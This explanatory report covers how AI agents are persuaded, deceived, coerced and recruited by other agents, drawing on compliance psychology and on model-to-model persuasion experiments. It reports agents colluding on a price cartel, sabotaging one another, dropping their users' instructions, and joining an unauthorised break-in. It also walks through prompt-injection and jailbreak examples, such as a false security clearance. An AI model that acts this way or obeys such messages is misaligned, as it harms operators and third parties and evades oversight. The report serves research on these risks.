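# How susceptible AI agents are to persuasion and recruitment by other AI agents

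## What it means for one AI agent to persuade or recruit another

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps, such as searching the web, editing files, running programs and sending messages. Some of the messages it reads come from other agents, and these can change what it concludes and does next. Researchers call this inter-agent influence, a term that covers harmless cases, such as one agent correcting another's arithmetic, as well as cases where one agent persuades another to break its rules.

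Software development is the ordinary example. A programmer who wants to change shared code submits a pull request, a proposed change that somebody else reviews before it goes in. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents opened more than 40% of the pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Agents also do a good deal of the reviewing. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review, in which 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a team of agents reviews nearly every pull request, but a person still gives the approval, according to the company's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*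 (2026).

Suppose an author agent proposes a change, a reviewer agent objects that it has a flaw, and the author disputes the objection. If the reviewer misread the code and the author points this out, a useful reviewer withdraws its objection. If the flaw is real and the author has merely written a confident paragraph about why it doesn't matter, a useful reviewer maintains its objection. The reviewer must judge which case it is in from only a message that disagrees with it.

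One faulty change usually does little damage, but the incident at OpenAI in July 2026 did more. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board, and hundreds of them joined a break-in at another company.

### Why a message can move an agent

A language model receives orders and evidence in the same context, which is all the text before it when it produces its next output. The context includes the standing instructions of the operator (whoever deploys the agent), the user's request, files, search results and messages from other agents. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) gives an example of why nobody can sort this text into orders and information once and for all. Someone emails to ask when the next product will come out. The email is information to report if the user has asked the agent to summarize the inbox,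 but a request to act on if the user has asked it to answer new mail.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models cannot keep commands and data apart by design, as database software can, because a model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far. Developers therefore try to train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the operator's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything a tool returns.

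The training works unevenly. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) conflicting instructions and varied only how the instructions were delivered. When two conflicting instructions were in one message, the models followed the first between 72% and 95% of the time. Putting them in separate messages lowered that rate by 20 to 61 percentage points. When an operator's policy at the top of the context conflicted with a later line, every Qwen model usually followed the later line, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models usually followed the policy. At most 2.92% of replies gave any sign of a conflict. The instructions concerned small matters, such as how to capitalise a field name, and came without arguments, so the experiment did not test persuasion. It does show that an instruction's position can determine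 whether a model follows it.

The distance between conflicting instructions also matters. Kariyappa and Suh told Google's Gemma-4-31B to answer only in English and later asked it for an answer in French. The model kept to the first instruction 61.7% of the time when one unrelated exchange came in between, and never when there were eight. Yet when they asked the same model whether the new request conflicted with an earlier instruction, it was almost always right. The model could detect the conflict but mostly didn't act on it unless it was asked about it separately.

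Training also encourages models to agree. Developers reward them for being helpful, mostly in settings where the other party is a user with a request. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) acknowledges that agents have had little exposure to senders who set out to exploit them. The tendency to agree also appears between models. For *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) wanted pairs of models to disagree about trivia questions. They had to make each model answer alone first, because a model that saw its partner's answer generally adopted it, even when it would have answered differently by itself.

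Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's models should behave, states that Claude need not follow the instructions of an agent it doesn't work for, and that it should treat instructions inside documents and tool results as information. When an agent directs subordinate agents, however, its messages to them count as an operator's or a user's. The rule helps much less against a message that gives reasons than against one that gives orders, because it requires the model to weigh information.

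### Persuasion, deception, coercion and recruitment

In this report, the persuader is the agent that tries to influence another agent, and the target is the agent it tries to influence. Persuasion changes the target's beliefs or choices through arguments, information or framing, without lies or threats. Deception changes the target's choices by giving it false beliefs. Coercion changes the target's choices by threatening or imposing penalties. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) make this distinction in *Inter-Agent Influence*, where they tested all three in four simulated work settings and persuasion alone in a fifth.

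In the code review, the author agent persuades when it argues that no outside user can reach the faulty line. It deceives when it reports that a failed test passed. It coerces when it threatens to file complaints against the reviewer until the change is merged. The reviewer has a task to complete and tools it depends on, and Smith and colleagues point out that another agent can put those at risk. A threat can therefore be coercive even though it is far from clear that a reviewer agent can suffer.

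These distinctions are less clear in practice. The author might claim that a firewall already blocks the dangerous traffic, which neither agent can check. If the claim is false, an experimenter has to decide whether to count it as deception or an honest error, and the transcript doesn't always show which it was.

Recruitment means bringing an agent into a continuing joint effort that its operator did not assign, whether by argument, lies or threats. In Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents played competing sellers with the same costs, each with the goal of maximising its own profit. When they were given a private channel, one agent opened by arguing that a price war would hurt everyone's margins and offered to coordinate. By the third round, this persuasion had led to a cartel with agreed minimum prices.

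Joint efforts of this kind can be benign. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different language, and in many runs they sabotaged one another. In several runs with the model Mythos 5, the agents instead proposed a performance contest, and in one of these the losers conceded and dropped their own users' instructions. This was probably better than sabotage, but no user had approved the agents' deal.

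Security researchers use two terms that overlap with persuasion and recruitment. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material an agent reads, which the agent follows as if its user had given them. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes both as failures to rank instructions correctly. In a jailbreak, a user's instruction overrides the system's instruction to be safe, and in a prompt injection, a tool's output overrides the user's instruction.

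A jailbreak is distinguished by the kind of rule the agent breaks. In a prompt injection, the agent treats text from a third party as having authority it doesn't have. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* accordingly defines the attack by its source, a third party who is neither the user nor the AI. Persuasion doesn't require false authority. The reviewer is supposed to read the author's explanation, so an explanation that changes its decision has reached it through a legitimate channel.

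One message can fall under several of these headings. The author of the submitted code might add a comment falsely stating that the security team has cleared the change and that reviewers should approve it. The false clearance is deception. If the reviewer obeys the comment as though its operator had written it, the comment is also a prompt injection. If approval means helping with something the reviewer's safety training forbids, the comment is a jailbreak too. If the reviewer goes on approving that author's changes as part of a shared project, the author has recruited it. Real attacks have moved towards such mixtures. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective ones now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by pretexts and false trust. One attack from 2025, an email that looked like routine office follow-up and falsely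 told the assistant it had authorisation, worked in half of the tests.

### Measuring susceptibility

An agent's susceptibility is how much more often it changes its belief or action when another agent tries to influence it than when none does. Suppose a reviewer agent receives 100 flawed proposals from an author that doesn't argue for them, and approves 10. It then receives the same 100 from an author that tries to persuade it, and approves 28. Its susceptibility to that persuader on those proposals is 18 percentage points, not 28, because it would have approved 10 anyway.

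With only 100 proposals on each side, and treating the two sets of decisions as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 18-point difference is roughly 7 to 29 points. The two conditions also have to match in everything except the persuasion. If the persuading author can try again after a rejection and the silent one can't, part of the difference comes from the second chance.

Other studies measure agreement in place of approval. Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, ask the target to rate a claim from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support) before and after a conversation. They divide any rise by the largest rise that was possible:

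(final score − initial score) / (5 − initial score)

A target that moves from 2 to 4 has covered two of the three available steps and scores 0.67. If the target's score falls, the change is divided by the initial score minus 1, so a target that moves from 2 to 1 scores −1, meaning the attempt backfired completely. A model's susceptibility is its average score over many such conversations.

### Why resistance alone is a bad goal

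A lower score on these measures is not always better. A reviewer that never changes its mind would approve the same 10 flawed proposals whatever anyone told it, so its susceptibility would be zero, a perfect score. But if it had also wrongly rejected 100 sound proposals, it would still approve none of them after receiving an honest explanation of each mistake.

Training a model only to resist persuasion can also make it reject valid corrections. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues tested models on items where half challenged a correct answer with a wrong argument and half challenged a wrong answer with a correct argument. Before training, the small model Llama-3.1-8B kept its correct answers 27% of the time and accepted corrections 59% of the time. After training only on examples of resistance, it kept correct answers 55% of the time but accepted corrections only 19% of the time, and its overall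 accuracy fell. When trained instead on a balanced mix of resistance and acceptance, it kept correct answers 62% of the time and accepted corrections 60% of the time.

The goal is therefore to reduce unwarranted changes of mind. A change is unwarranted when its cause has no bearing on whether the claim is true or the action is right, as with repetition or the sender's apparent status. An agent's refusal to change its mind can be unwarranted for the same reason. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) finds that models endorse a claim far more readily when it appears as their own earlier judgment, which is not evidence for the claim, and argues that resistance has no epistemic justification in itself.

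Trivia makes the distinction look easier than it is, because the correct answers are known. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that their balanced model switched answers when it assigned the rival answer a higher probability, and that knowing whether the rival answer was correct did not significantly improve predictions of when it would switch. In trivia, plausible answers are mostly true, but a persuader with a plausible falsehood would presumably also succeed against a model that follows this rule.

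A developer also cannot simply set the right general level of trust. Anthropic tested models on reports from four scouts, one of whom lied at a fixed rate, and on group decisions in which individual members held facts the others lacked. More suspicion across the board helps a model discount the lying scout, but it hurts in the group decisions, where the model needs to listen to a lone dissenter against an apparent consensus.

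### Statements, beliefs and actions

An agent's statements, beliefs and actions can be inconsistent with each other. For example, a reviewer might write that the author has convinced it and then reject the change, or approve the change while repeating its objection. Experiments on persuasion differ in whether they record statements, beliefs or actions.

Bozdag and colleagues treat the target's reported agreement as a proxy for belief. This has some support, since the reports were consistent with the target's choices on multiple-choice tasks about actions and with the judgments of human annotators. But Stengel-Eskin and colleagues note that it is an open question whether language models have beliefs, and that a model that states a new view may be paying lip service to its partner. On a modest reading, a changed belief is a changed answer that persists when the model is asked again in a neutral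 setting, without the persuader present.

How a model responds to even a single argument depends on how it is asked. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models playing the person hearing an argument with the same models judging that person's reaction from outside. Every model was more resistant when judging from outside.

A model's actions can also contradict its reasoning. In one of Kariyappa and Suh's tests, the model noted in its written reasoning that its reply must not contain a secret access code, but then included the code in a reply that described the system's instructions in the form of a program. An operator who wants to know whether a reviewer will let a bad change through therefore needs to measure its decisions, because a rise in reported agreement is at best weak evidence of what it will decide. Psychologists have long had the same problem with people,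 whose accounts of their own beliefs are often inconsistent and often don't match their behaviour.

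## Recruitment, commitment and identity in research on people

Much of the research on compliance avoids this problem by recording what people do after someone makes a request. Robert Cialdini, a social psychologist who studied how salespeople and fundraisers work, sorted their methods into six principles: reciprocity, consistency, social validation (now usually called social proof), liking, authority and scarcity. He later added a seventh, unity. Studies of AI agents draw most on consistency, social proof and unity, and also on research into failing projects and religious conversion. Whether a finding is likely to carry over to AI agents depends on why the tactic works on people, which psychologists often still dispute.

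### A small request before a large one

Foot-in-the-door means getting agreement to a small request first so that a larger one is more likely to succeed. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested it in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966) by telephoning housewives in California and asking whether several men could come into their homes and list all their household products. About 22% of the women agreed when asked this straight away, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap some days earlier. Familiarity with the caller explains little of the gap, because only 28% of women who had just heard about the caller's organisation beforehand agreed.

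In a second experiment, Freedman and Fraser asked homeowners to accept a large road-safety billboard in the front yard. Fewer than 17% of those who had received no earlier request agreed, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a small road-safety sign two weeks before. When the small request had a different theme, or was a petition instead of a sign, about 48% agreed. The second request came from a different person with no apparent link to the first, so the homeowners weren't just doing another favour for someone they knew.

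The usual explanation is Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which holds that people work out their own attitudes partly by observing what they do. A woman who puts up the small sign without pressure or payment concludes that she is someone who supports good causes, and agreeing to the billboard is consistent with that. If this is right, paying her for the first act should spoil the effect, because the money gives her another explanation for what she did. Zuckerman, Lazzaro and Waldgeir found this pattern in 1979. Among people who had given a short interview unpaid, 64% agreed to a long one, compared with 33% of those paid $1.50 for the short interview and 45% of those who had received no earlier request.

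A simpler explanation is consistency, which Isenberg and Brauer (2022) define as complying with one's own beliefs, actions and statements. On this account, the homeowner only has to remember what she agreed to and prefer not to contradict it. She doesn't need to have learned anything about herself.

Other evidence counts against self-perception theory. The theory implies that a more effortful first request should have a larger effect, but Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon found no such relation when they pooled the existing experiments in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984), and they judged the theory seriously flawed as an explanation. Dolinski (2009) also reported a result he considered a serious challenge to it. In *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, Burger (1999) concluded that several processes operate together, including self-perception, consistency and reactance, which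 is resistance from people who feel pushed.

The average effect is also much smaller than the first experiments suggested. Dillard and his colleagues put the correlation between receiving the small request and complying with the larger one at 0.17, even under the best conditions. If half of all participants comply, that corresponds to about 58% with the small request and 42% without it. Freedman and Fraser's results work out to about 0.32 for the household visit and 0.59 for the billboard. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* notes that nobody has obtained an effect of the original size again. In its direct replication, the tactic worked in Ukraine but not in Poland in 2003, and in neither country in 2013.

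The effect also occurs only under fairly narrow conditions. Dillard and colleagues found that the request had to serve a good cause, so an invitation to break rules would qualify only if the persuader could present it as serving one. *Does a Low-Cost Act of Support Produce Slacktivism or Commitment?* adds that people must feel free to refuse, and contrasts the effect with "slacktivism", in which a token act of support makes people less likely to do more.

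### Raising the cost after agreement

A requester using the low-ball technique gets someone to agree to a request and then makes it more demanding. In the first published experiment, by Cialdini and colleagues in 1978, students agreed to take part in a psychology study and only then learned that it began at seven in the morning. Of these students, 53% turned up, compared with 24% of those told the time at the outset. Under this report's definitions, the tactic is deception whenever the requester misleads the person about the request's demands to win the first agreement.

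*The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) combined 19 such comparisons. After a low-ball, 53.7% of people complied, compared with 32.6% of those who heard the full terms at the start, a susceptibility of 21 percentage points. Weighting the 19 comparisons equally gives 22 points, so a few large studies aren't responsible for the result. On the correlation scale, the effect is 0.21, close to the foot-in-the-door figure. However, all the studies came from published articles, and journals tend to favour positive results.

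The size of the increase seems to matter a lot. In one of the studies, researchers asked people for a total of $2 for cancer charities. About 26% gave it when that was the only request, compared with 41% of those first asked for $1.50 and 11% of those first asked for 50 cents. The increase was large in all four comparisons in which the low-ball failed to raise compliance.

Burger and Caputo discuss three explanations for the effect. People may feel committed to the action, they may feel they owe something to the requester, or they may worry about looking insincere or cheap. The effect shrank or disappeared when a different person announced the worse terms, which suggests that people feel obligated to the first requester. It was also weaker when the experimenter interrupted people before they could say yes aloud. This fits a concern about appearances, though a public promise may instead work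 by creating a stronger commitment. Burger and Caputo think all three processes probably contribute. The foot-in-the-door effect, by contrast, survived a change of requester in Freedman and Fraser's study.

### Staying with a failing course of action

In escalation of commitment, a person's own earlier decision creates the pressure to continue, so no one has to make a second request. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, 240 undergraduates made financial decisions for an imaginary company. Some chose which of its two divisions would receive $10 million, while others were told that a previous officer had made the choice. Everyone then saw how the divisions had performed over five years and divided another $20 million between them. The students gave a division the most money when they had chosen it themselves and it had done badly. Staw attributed this to self-justification, because cutting the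 division's funding would have meant admitting a mistake.

Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 400 people and confirmed only part of the original result. People gave more money to a division they had chosen than to one they had inherited, by 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.49 in the original. But they gave less after bad results than after good ones, the reverse of what Staw found. After bad results, people gave an average of $8.4 million, less than half of the new money, to a division they had chosen and $7.0 million to one they had inherited. After good results, the figures were $11.5 million and $9.0 million. People therefore favoured their own earlier choices whether or not those choices had failed.

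The effect of responsibility also appears when people can lose real money. Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2023), in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions*, had people play a card game modelled on poker, in which they repeatedly chose between quitting and paying to continue. They continued more often after bets they had placed themselves than after bets the computer had placed for them. They also continued more often when they had preferred the initial bet and when the outcomes were described as losses. Responsibility prevented some errors as well as causing others, since people without it were more likely to abandon good hands too early.

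People are more likely to continue a project if they have already spent money on it, which economists call the sunk-cost effect. Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, found clear evidence for it across 98 effect sizes, especially among students and young people, and found that familiarity with economics did not reliably protect against it. Part of the apparent effect may be reasonable, though. Ting (2009), in *The Effect of Goal Distance on Goal Value and Escalation of Commitment*, points out that people who have spent more on a project have usually also made more progress, and being close to the end can be a good reason to finish.

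Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, reviewed the proposed causes of escalation of commitment and found that the wish to save face was among the strongest. This suggests giving later decisions to someone who didn't make the first one. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested this idea in a working organisation and found conditional support.

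### Joining a high-commitment group

Recruitment into a group that takes over much of a person's life is harder to study by experiment, so most of the evidence comes from observation. In *Becoming a World-Saver* (1965), the sociologists John Lofland and Rodney Stark described the early American converts to a small religious movement, later identified as the Unification Church. They proposed that full conversion required seven conditions. Three concern the person before meeting the group: lasting tension, a habit of seeing problems in religious terms, and a search for new religious answers. The person must then meet the group at a turning point in life, form a close bond with a member, have few outside ties that discourage conversion, and spend a lot of time with the group.

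Later research supported the social half of the model best. In 1980, David Snow and Cynthia Phillips compared the model with conversions to Nichiren Shoshu, a Buddhist movement, and found that only close bonds and intensive interaction seemed essential. In the same year, Stark and William Bainbridge published figures from Mormon missionaries in *Networks of Faith*. Calling at strangers' doors produced a convert about once in a thousand attempts, while meetings at the home of a Mormon friend or relative succeeded about half the time. The comparison exaggerates the effect of friendship, because people who agree to meet missionaries at a friend's house are probably already interested.

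Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi, had a better comparison group. All of his subjects had applied and been accepted, but some withdrew before the summer. Those who withdrew held similar political views to those who went, but had fewer close ties to other participants.

A rival account, popular in the 1970s, held that groups converted people by brainwashing them, using isolation and pressure to override their will. The idea came from reports about prisoners in the Korean War, which also helped prompt William McGuire's research on inoculation against persuasion. For *The Making of a Moonie* (1984), Eileen Barker followed about 1,000 people who attended Unification Church workshops in Britain in 1979. If the workshops could override people's wills, most of those attending would be expected to join. About one in ten did, and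 fewer than one in twenty were still full-time members a few years later.

Barker's figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that recruitment is irresistible. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki has defended a narrower use of "brainwashing", for methods that keep existing members by making it emotionally painful to leave. Barker's figures are less direct evidence about that claim, which concerns something closer to coercion than to persuasion.

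### Identity and sacrifice

People can favour a group without having close ties to its members. Henri Tajfel and colleagues showed this in 1971 with schoolboys in Bristol. They divided the boys at random but told them the groups were based on which of two painters they preferred. The boys never met as groups and couldn't reward themselves, yet they awarded more money to anonymous members of their own group. Some accepted less for their group to increase its lead over the other. Social identity theory, which Tajfel and John Turner developed from results like these, holds that people base part of their self-image on their groups and want those groups to compare well with others.

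Sharing a group increases cooperation modestly on average. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu's meta-analysis *Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (2014) found that people cooperated more with members of their own group by 0.32 standard deviations. The effect was 0.19 when the other person could do nothing in return and 0.42 when each person's outcome depended on the other's choice. It was also larger when both people knew they shared a group. Some of what looks like loyalty is therefore probably an expectation that fellow members will reciprocate.

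Identity fusion is a much stronger attachment, in which people feel at one with a group but their personal identity stays important to them. William Swann and colleagues measure it partly by asking people to choose between diagrams in which a circle for the self overlaps more or less with a circle for the group. In a 2010 study, strongly fused Spaniards were more likely than others to say they would die to save several fellow Spaniards. That choice was hypothetical, but Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues surveyed Libyan revolutionaries during the 2011 war. Asked which group they were most fused with, 45% of front-line fighters chose their battalion over their families, compared with 28% of those in supporting roles. Fighting together may have produced the fusion, so the survey can't establish that fusion led them to fight.

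Cialdini's principle of unity, which he added in *Pre-Suasion* (2016), is that people are more easily influenced by someone they regard as one of their own. He distinguishes this from liking, which can come from similarity alone. In an identity appeal, the persuader applies the principle by arguing that the target should comply because they belong to the same group. The evidence above makes it plausible that such appeals help persuade people, but most of it concerns generosity or loyalty towards a group, and people can be loyal to a group without accepting every request made in its name.

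### Conformity and social proof

Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s tested whether people would go along with a group that was plainly wrong. A participant had to pick which of three lines matched a fourth after hearing several others, all working for Asch, choose the same wrong line. People working alone almost never made a mistake. In the group, participants gave the wrong answer on about 37% of the trials in which the others did, although roughly a quarter of participants never did. When one other person gave the right answer, errors fell by about three quarters. The effect has replicated better than foot-in-the-door. Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader found an error rate of 33% in Switzerland in 2023, which fell to 25% when they paid participants for correct answers.

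In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons people conform. One is informational influence, or social proof, where people treat others' answers as evidence. The other is normative influence, where people conform to avoid disapproval or exclusion. Asch's participants made far fewer errors when they could write their answers privately, which means much of their conformity was normative.

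Social proof can influence people even when nobody is watching, and a shared identity may strengthen it. In a 2008 experiment by Noah Goldstein, Cialdini and Vladas Griskevicius, 37% of hotel guests reused their towels after reading a standard environmental message, compared with 49% of those told that most previous guests in their room had done so. Gerd Bohner and Lena Schlüter found no advantage for the second kind of message in German hotels in 2014, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

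### Predictions for agents

Language models learn from human writing, so an agent might reproduce a human pattern without having the motive behind it. A good test therefore also checks whether the effect disappears when its supposed cause is missing. Four predictions, some of which researchers have since tested on models, require only text in the agent's context, such as a record of past statements:

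- An agent that has agreed to a small request should grant a related larger one more often, even if a different agent makes it. Deleting the first agreement from the context should remove the effect.
- An agent that has accepted a task should tolerate a modest rise in its cost more often than an agent that learns the full cost at the start.
- An agent should keep to a failing plan longer when the record shows that it chose the plan itself. A new agent that receives the same results without that history should abandon the plan sooner.
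- Several agents that give the same wrong answer should sway another agent even when its own answer is private, and one dissenter should weaken their influence.

Four others require something that an agent may lack:

- If an agent cares about its reputation with a particular partner, the low-ball should work less well when a different agent announces the higher cost.
- If an agent fears exclusion, or has learned to act as though it does, it should conform more when the group can see its answer.
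- Recruitment through personal ties should become easier with repeated contact only if the agent has lasting memory, which could be as simple as a file of notes that it rereads.
- An appeal to a shared identity as AIs should have a small effect by itself and a larger one where agents expect to deal with each other again, which requires both memory and reputation. Anything like fusion would presumably also need a shared history.

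## Experiments on changing a model's beliefs

In the simplest experiments on persuasion between models, one model argues for a claim, another answers, and researchers record how far the second model's stated position moves. The models have no jobs, tools or teammates. These conversations are easy to run by the thousand, so researchers can compare many models and many kinds of message.

### One model argues with another

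In *Persuade Me If You Can*, Bozdag and colleagues ran each conversation in this order:

1. The target reads a claim, says what it thinks and gives an agreement score from 1 to 5. The researchers reuse this opening for every persuader that faces the target, so all of them start from the same point.
2. The persuader reads the answer and argues for the claim. Its instructions tell it to do this whatever its own opinion is.
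3. The target replies and gives a new score.
4. The exchange continues until the persuader has made four arguments, or only one in the short version. It ends early if the target reports complete support.
5. A final prompt reminds the target of the claim and asks for its decision. The result is the change from the first score to this last one, as a share of the change that was possible.

Of the claims, 961 were contested, such as whether shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat, and 817 were false answers to factual questions. A target can reasonably change its position on a contested claim, but moving towards a false answer probably means abandoning a correct one. Some answers may be mislabelled as false. The paper gives as an example of misinformation the claim that veins look blue because of how red and blue light penetrate tissue, which is close to the accepted explanation.

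The 2025 results are mainly of historical interest, since they concern models such as GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B were about equally persuasive, and roughly 30% more persuasive than Claude 3 Haiku. Persuaders ranked in much the same order on misinformation and contested claims, but targets did not. GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant than Llama-3.3-70B to misinformation, yet it was fairly easily persuaded on contested claims. On those claims, it was the most resistant target after one argument, but after four it had changed its position more than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Most persuaders had their largest effect with their first two arguments. They were also more persuasive when they already agreed with the claim, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* reports the same pattern in debates on subjective questions.

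GPT-4o was only relatively resistant to misinformation. In a separate test reported in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, 2025), repeated misleading arguments reduced its accuracy to 27%.

### Agreement without a change of mind

A target may report agreement because agreeing is the polite way to continue a conversation. Bozdag and colleagues found signs of this in the misinformation conversations, where agreement fell at the final question for every persuader. They think strong targets had talked weaker persuaders out of the false claim and then reported agreeing with the persuaders' new position, so the targets' scores dropped when the final prompt restated the original claim.

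The researchers also asked people to read 125 conversations and judge the target's position. When sorted into agree, disagree and neutral, these judgments matched the target's own reports 76% of the time. This shows that the scores are consistent with the messages, but the target could be agreeing out of politeness in both. A multiple-choice test is more informative because the target has to choose the false answer over the true one. In 64% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, the target both reported support and chose the false answer.

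A bigger weakness is that the protocol compares a target's answers before and after persuasion but has no control condition without persuasion. Some models' answers vary even when nobody argues with them. When Bozdag and colleagues asked models for their opinions on the same claims five times, the starting score previously recorded for Llama-3.1-8B matched its most common answer only 16% of the time. For the other four models they checked, the figure was between 57% and 75%.

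Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) included a baseline with no persuasive tactic. They asked models for a position on a controversial topic, asked again after the intervention, and asked once more after eight unrelated questions. OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1-nano changed its position and kept the new one in 69% of trials with an appeal to authority and 52% of baseline trials, so its susceptibility to the appeal was about 18 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B changed its position in 87% of baseline trials and less often under every persuasive tactic. Without the baseline, what was mostly inconsistency would have looked like extreme susceptibility to persuasion.

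The unrelated questions were meant to show whether a change lasts. In about a fifth of trials with persuasion, GPT-4.1-nano changed its position and then went back, while the other two models rarely did. But the earlier conversation was still in context at the final question, so a model could repeat its new position simply because it had already stated it. Asking the final question in a new conversation would rule this out, but the model would no longer have the argument in its context. An agent keeps a new "belief" only while the text that produced it remains in its context, unless the agent saves notes or its developer trains it on the exchange.

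### Does reasoning protect a target?

Many recent models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes them harder to persuade and more persuasive. In the main test, a target model first answered multiple-choice questions. For questions it got right, a persuader then sent one message arguing for a particular wrong option, and the researchers counted how often the target switched to it.

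Targets with reasoning turned on switched less often, by an average of 3.4 percentage points when the persuader sent only its argument and 10.4 points when it also sent its reasoning. Telling an ordinary model to think step by step helped less. The test included only questions where switching was a mistake, so it doesn't show whether reasoning also makes models reject valid corrections, as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found with training for resistance alone.

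Reasoning substantially helped persuaders only when the target could see it. When the persuader reasoned privately, its success rate fell by 8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 points for Qwen3-32B, and rose by 1.7 points for Hunyuan-7B. When the persuader included its reasoning in the message, its success rate rose by about 21 points on average.

One would like to conclude that targets respond to better arguments, but Zhao and colleagues then replaced the attached reasoning with other text. The first three replacements in this table were as long as the original:

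| What the persuader attached to its argument | Targets that switched to the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| Its own reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless filler | 62.3% |
| Random text | 61.6% |
| Its conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from length, and repetition worked better than reasoning. Confusion alone can't explain this, because a target that lost track of the question and guessed among four options would choose the persuader's option about a quarter of the time, far below 62%. Content also mattered somewhat. Attaching another model's reasoning, which could contradict the persuader's argument, made the message less convincing than attaching nothing.

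These results may not generalise fully. The correct answer was always option A and the persuader's answer always option D. When the researchers swapped them, the pattern across models held but the absolute rates changed. Many commercial systems also hide a model's raw reasoning, so another agent would never receive it. A persuader can still write a long message, though, and an operator who reads only the target's final answer wouldn't know that the target changed its answer because of the message's length.

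### Judging between two advocates

Agents often have to choose between competing arguments, as a reviewer does when an author and a tester disagree about a code change. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied this with legal cases. They chose 15 appeals in the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed, so neither outcome was plainly wrong. Four models acted as advocates, writing arguments for both sides. Twenty model set-ups then acted as judges, each reading the facts and one argument per side.

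Every advocate argued for each side equally often on average, so a judge that looked only at the merits should have let each one win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured how far a judge departed from this. If two advocates met in *n* trials and won *m₁* and *m₂* of them, the judge's persuadability for that pair was

|*m₁* − *m₂*| / 2*n*

An advocate that wins 75 of 100 trials gives a score of 0.25. The maximum is 0.5, when one advocate wins every time.

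All 20 judges favoured some advocates over others. Averaged over all pairings, the stronger advocate won from 58% to about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. Some of this may be legitimate, because a good advocate can raise a point the judge would otherwise miss. Advocates given a summary of the arguments from the real case beat versions of themselves without it in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin. But two law graduates only partly agreed with the judges. Both graduates also ranked GPT-5.1 highest. The judges consistently found GPT-4o least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it lowest.

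A poor judge can also score low on this measure. GPT-5-nano, on its minimal reasoning setting, was among the least persuadable judges, but when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, it changed its verdict in 58% of trials. It apparently could not tell strong arguments from weak ones, and its verdicts were close to random. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the steadiest judge, changed its verdict in 11% of trials after the swap.

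The researchers then gave the judges an argument for one side only. Each judge first decided the case from the facts. In one version of the test, it then saw the facts afresh with an argument for the opposite result. In the other, it saw its own earlier verdict followed by a user's message making the same argument. The table shows how often a selection of judges reversed their verdicts:

| Judge | Opposing argument only | Own verdict, then opposing argument |
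|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, more thinking | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more thinking | 11% | 55% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no thinking | 29% | 88% |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 93% | 69% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 82% | 77% |

Seeing their own verdict made GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-32B more likely to keep it, as would be expected of people who want to be consistent, but it made the Claude models less likely to do so. Suttle and Lillis attribute the Claude result to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user. *Beyond Sycophancy* found that models favour claims presented as their own earlier judgment, so the two tendencies may compete, and which is stronger may vary by model. If so, whether another agent's argument succeeds could depend on whether the system presents that agent's messages as the user's.

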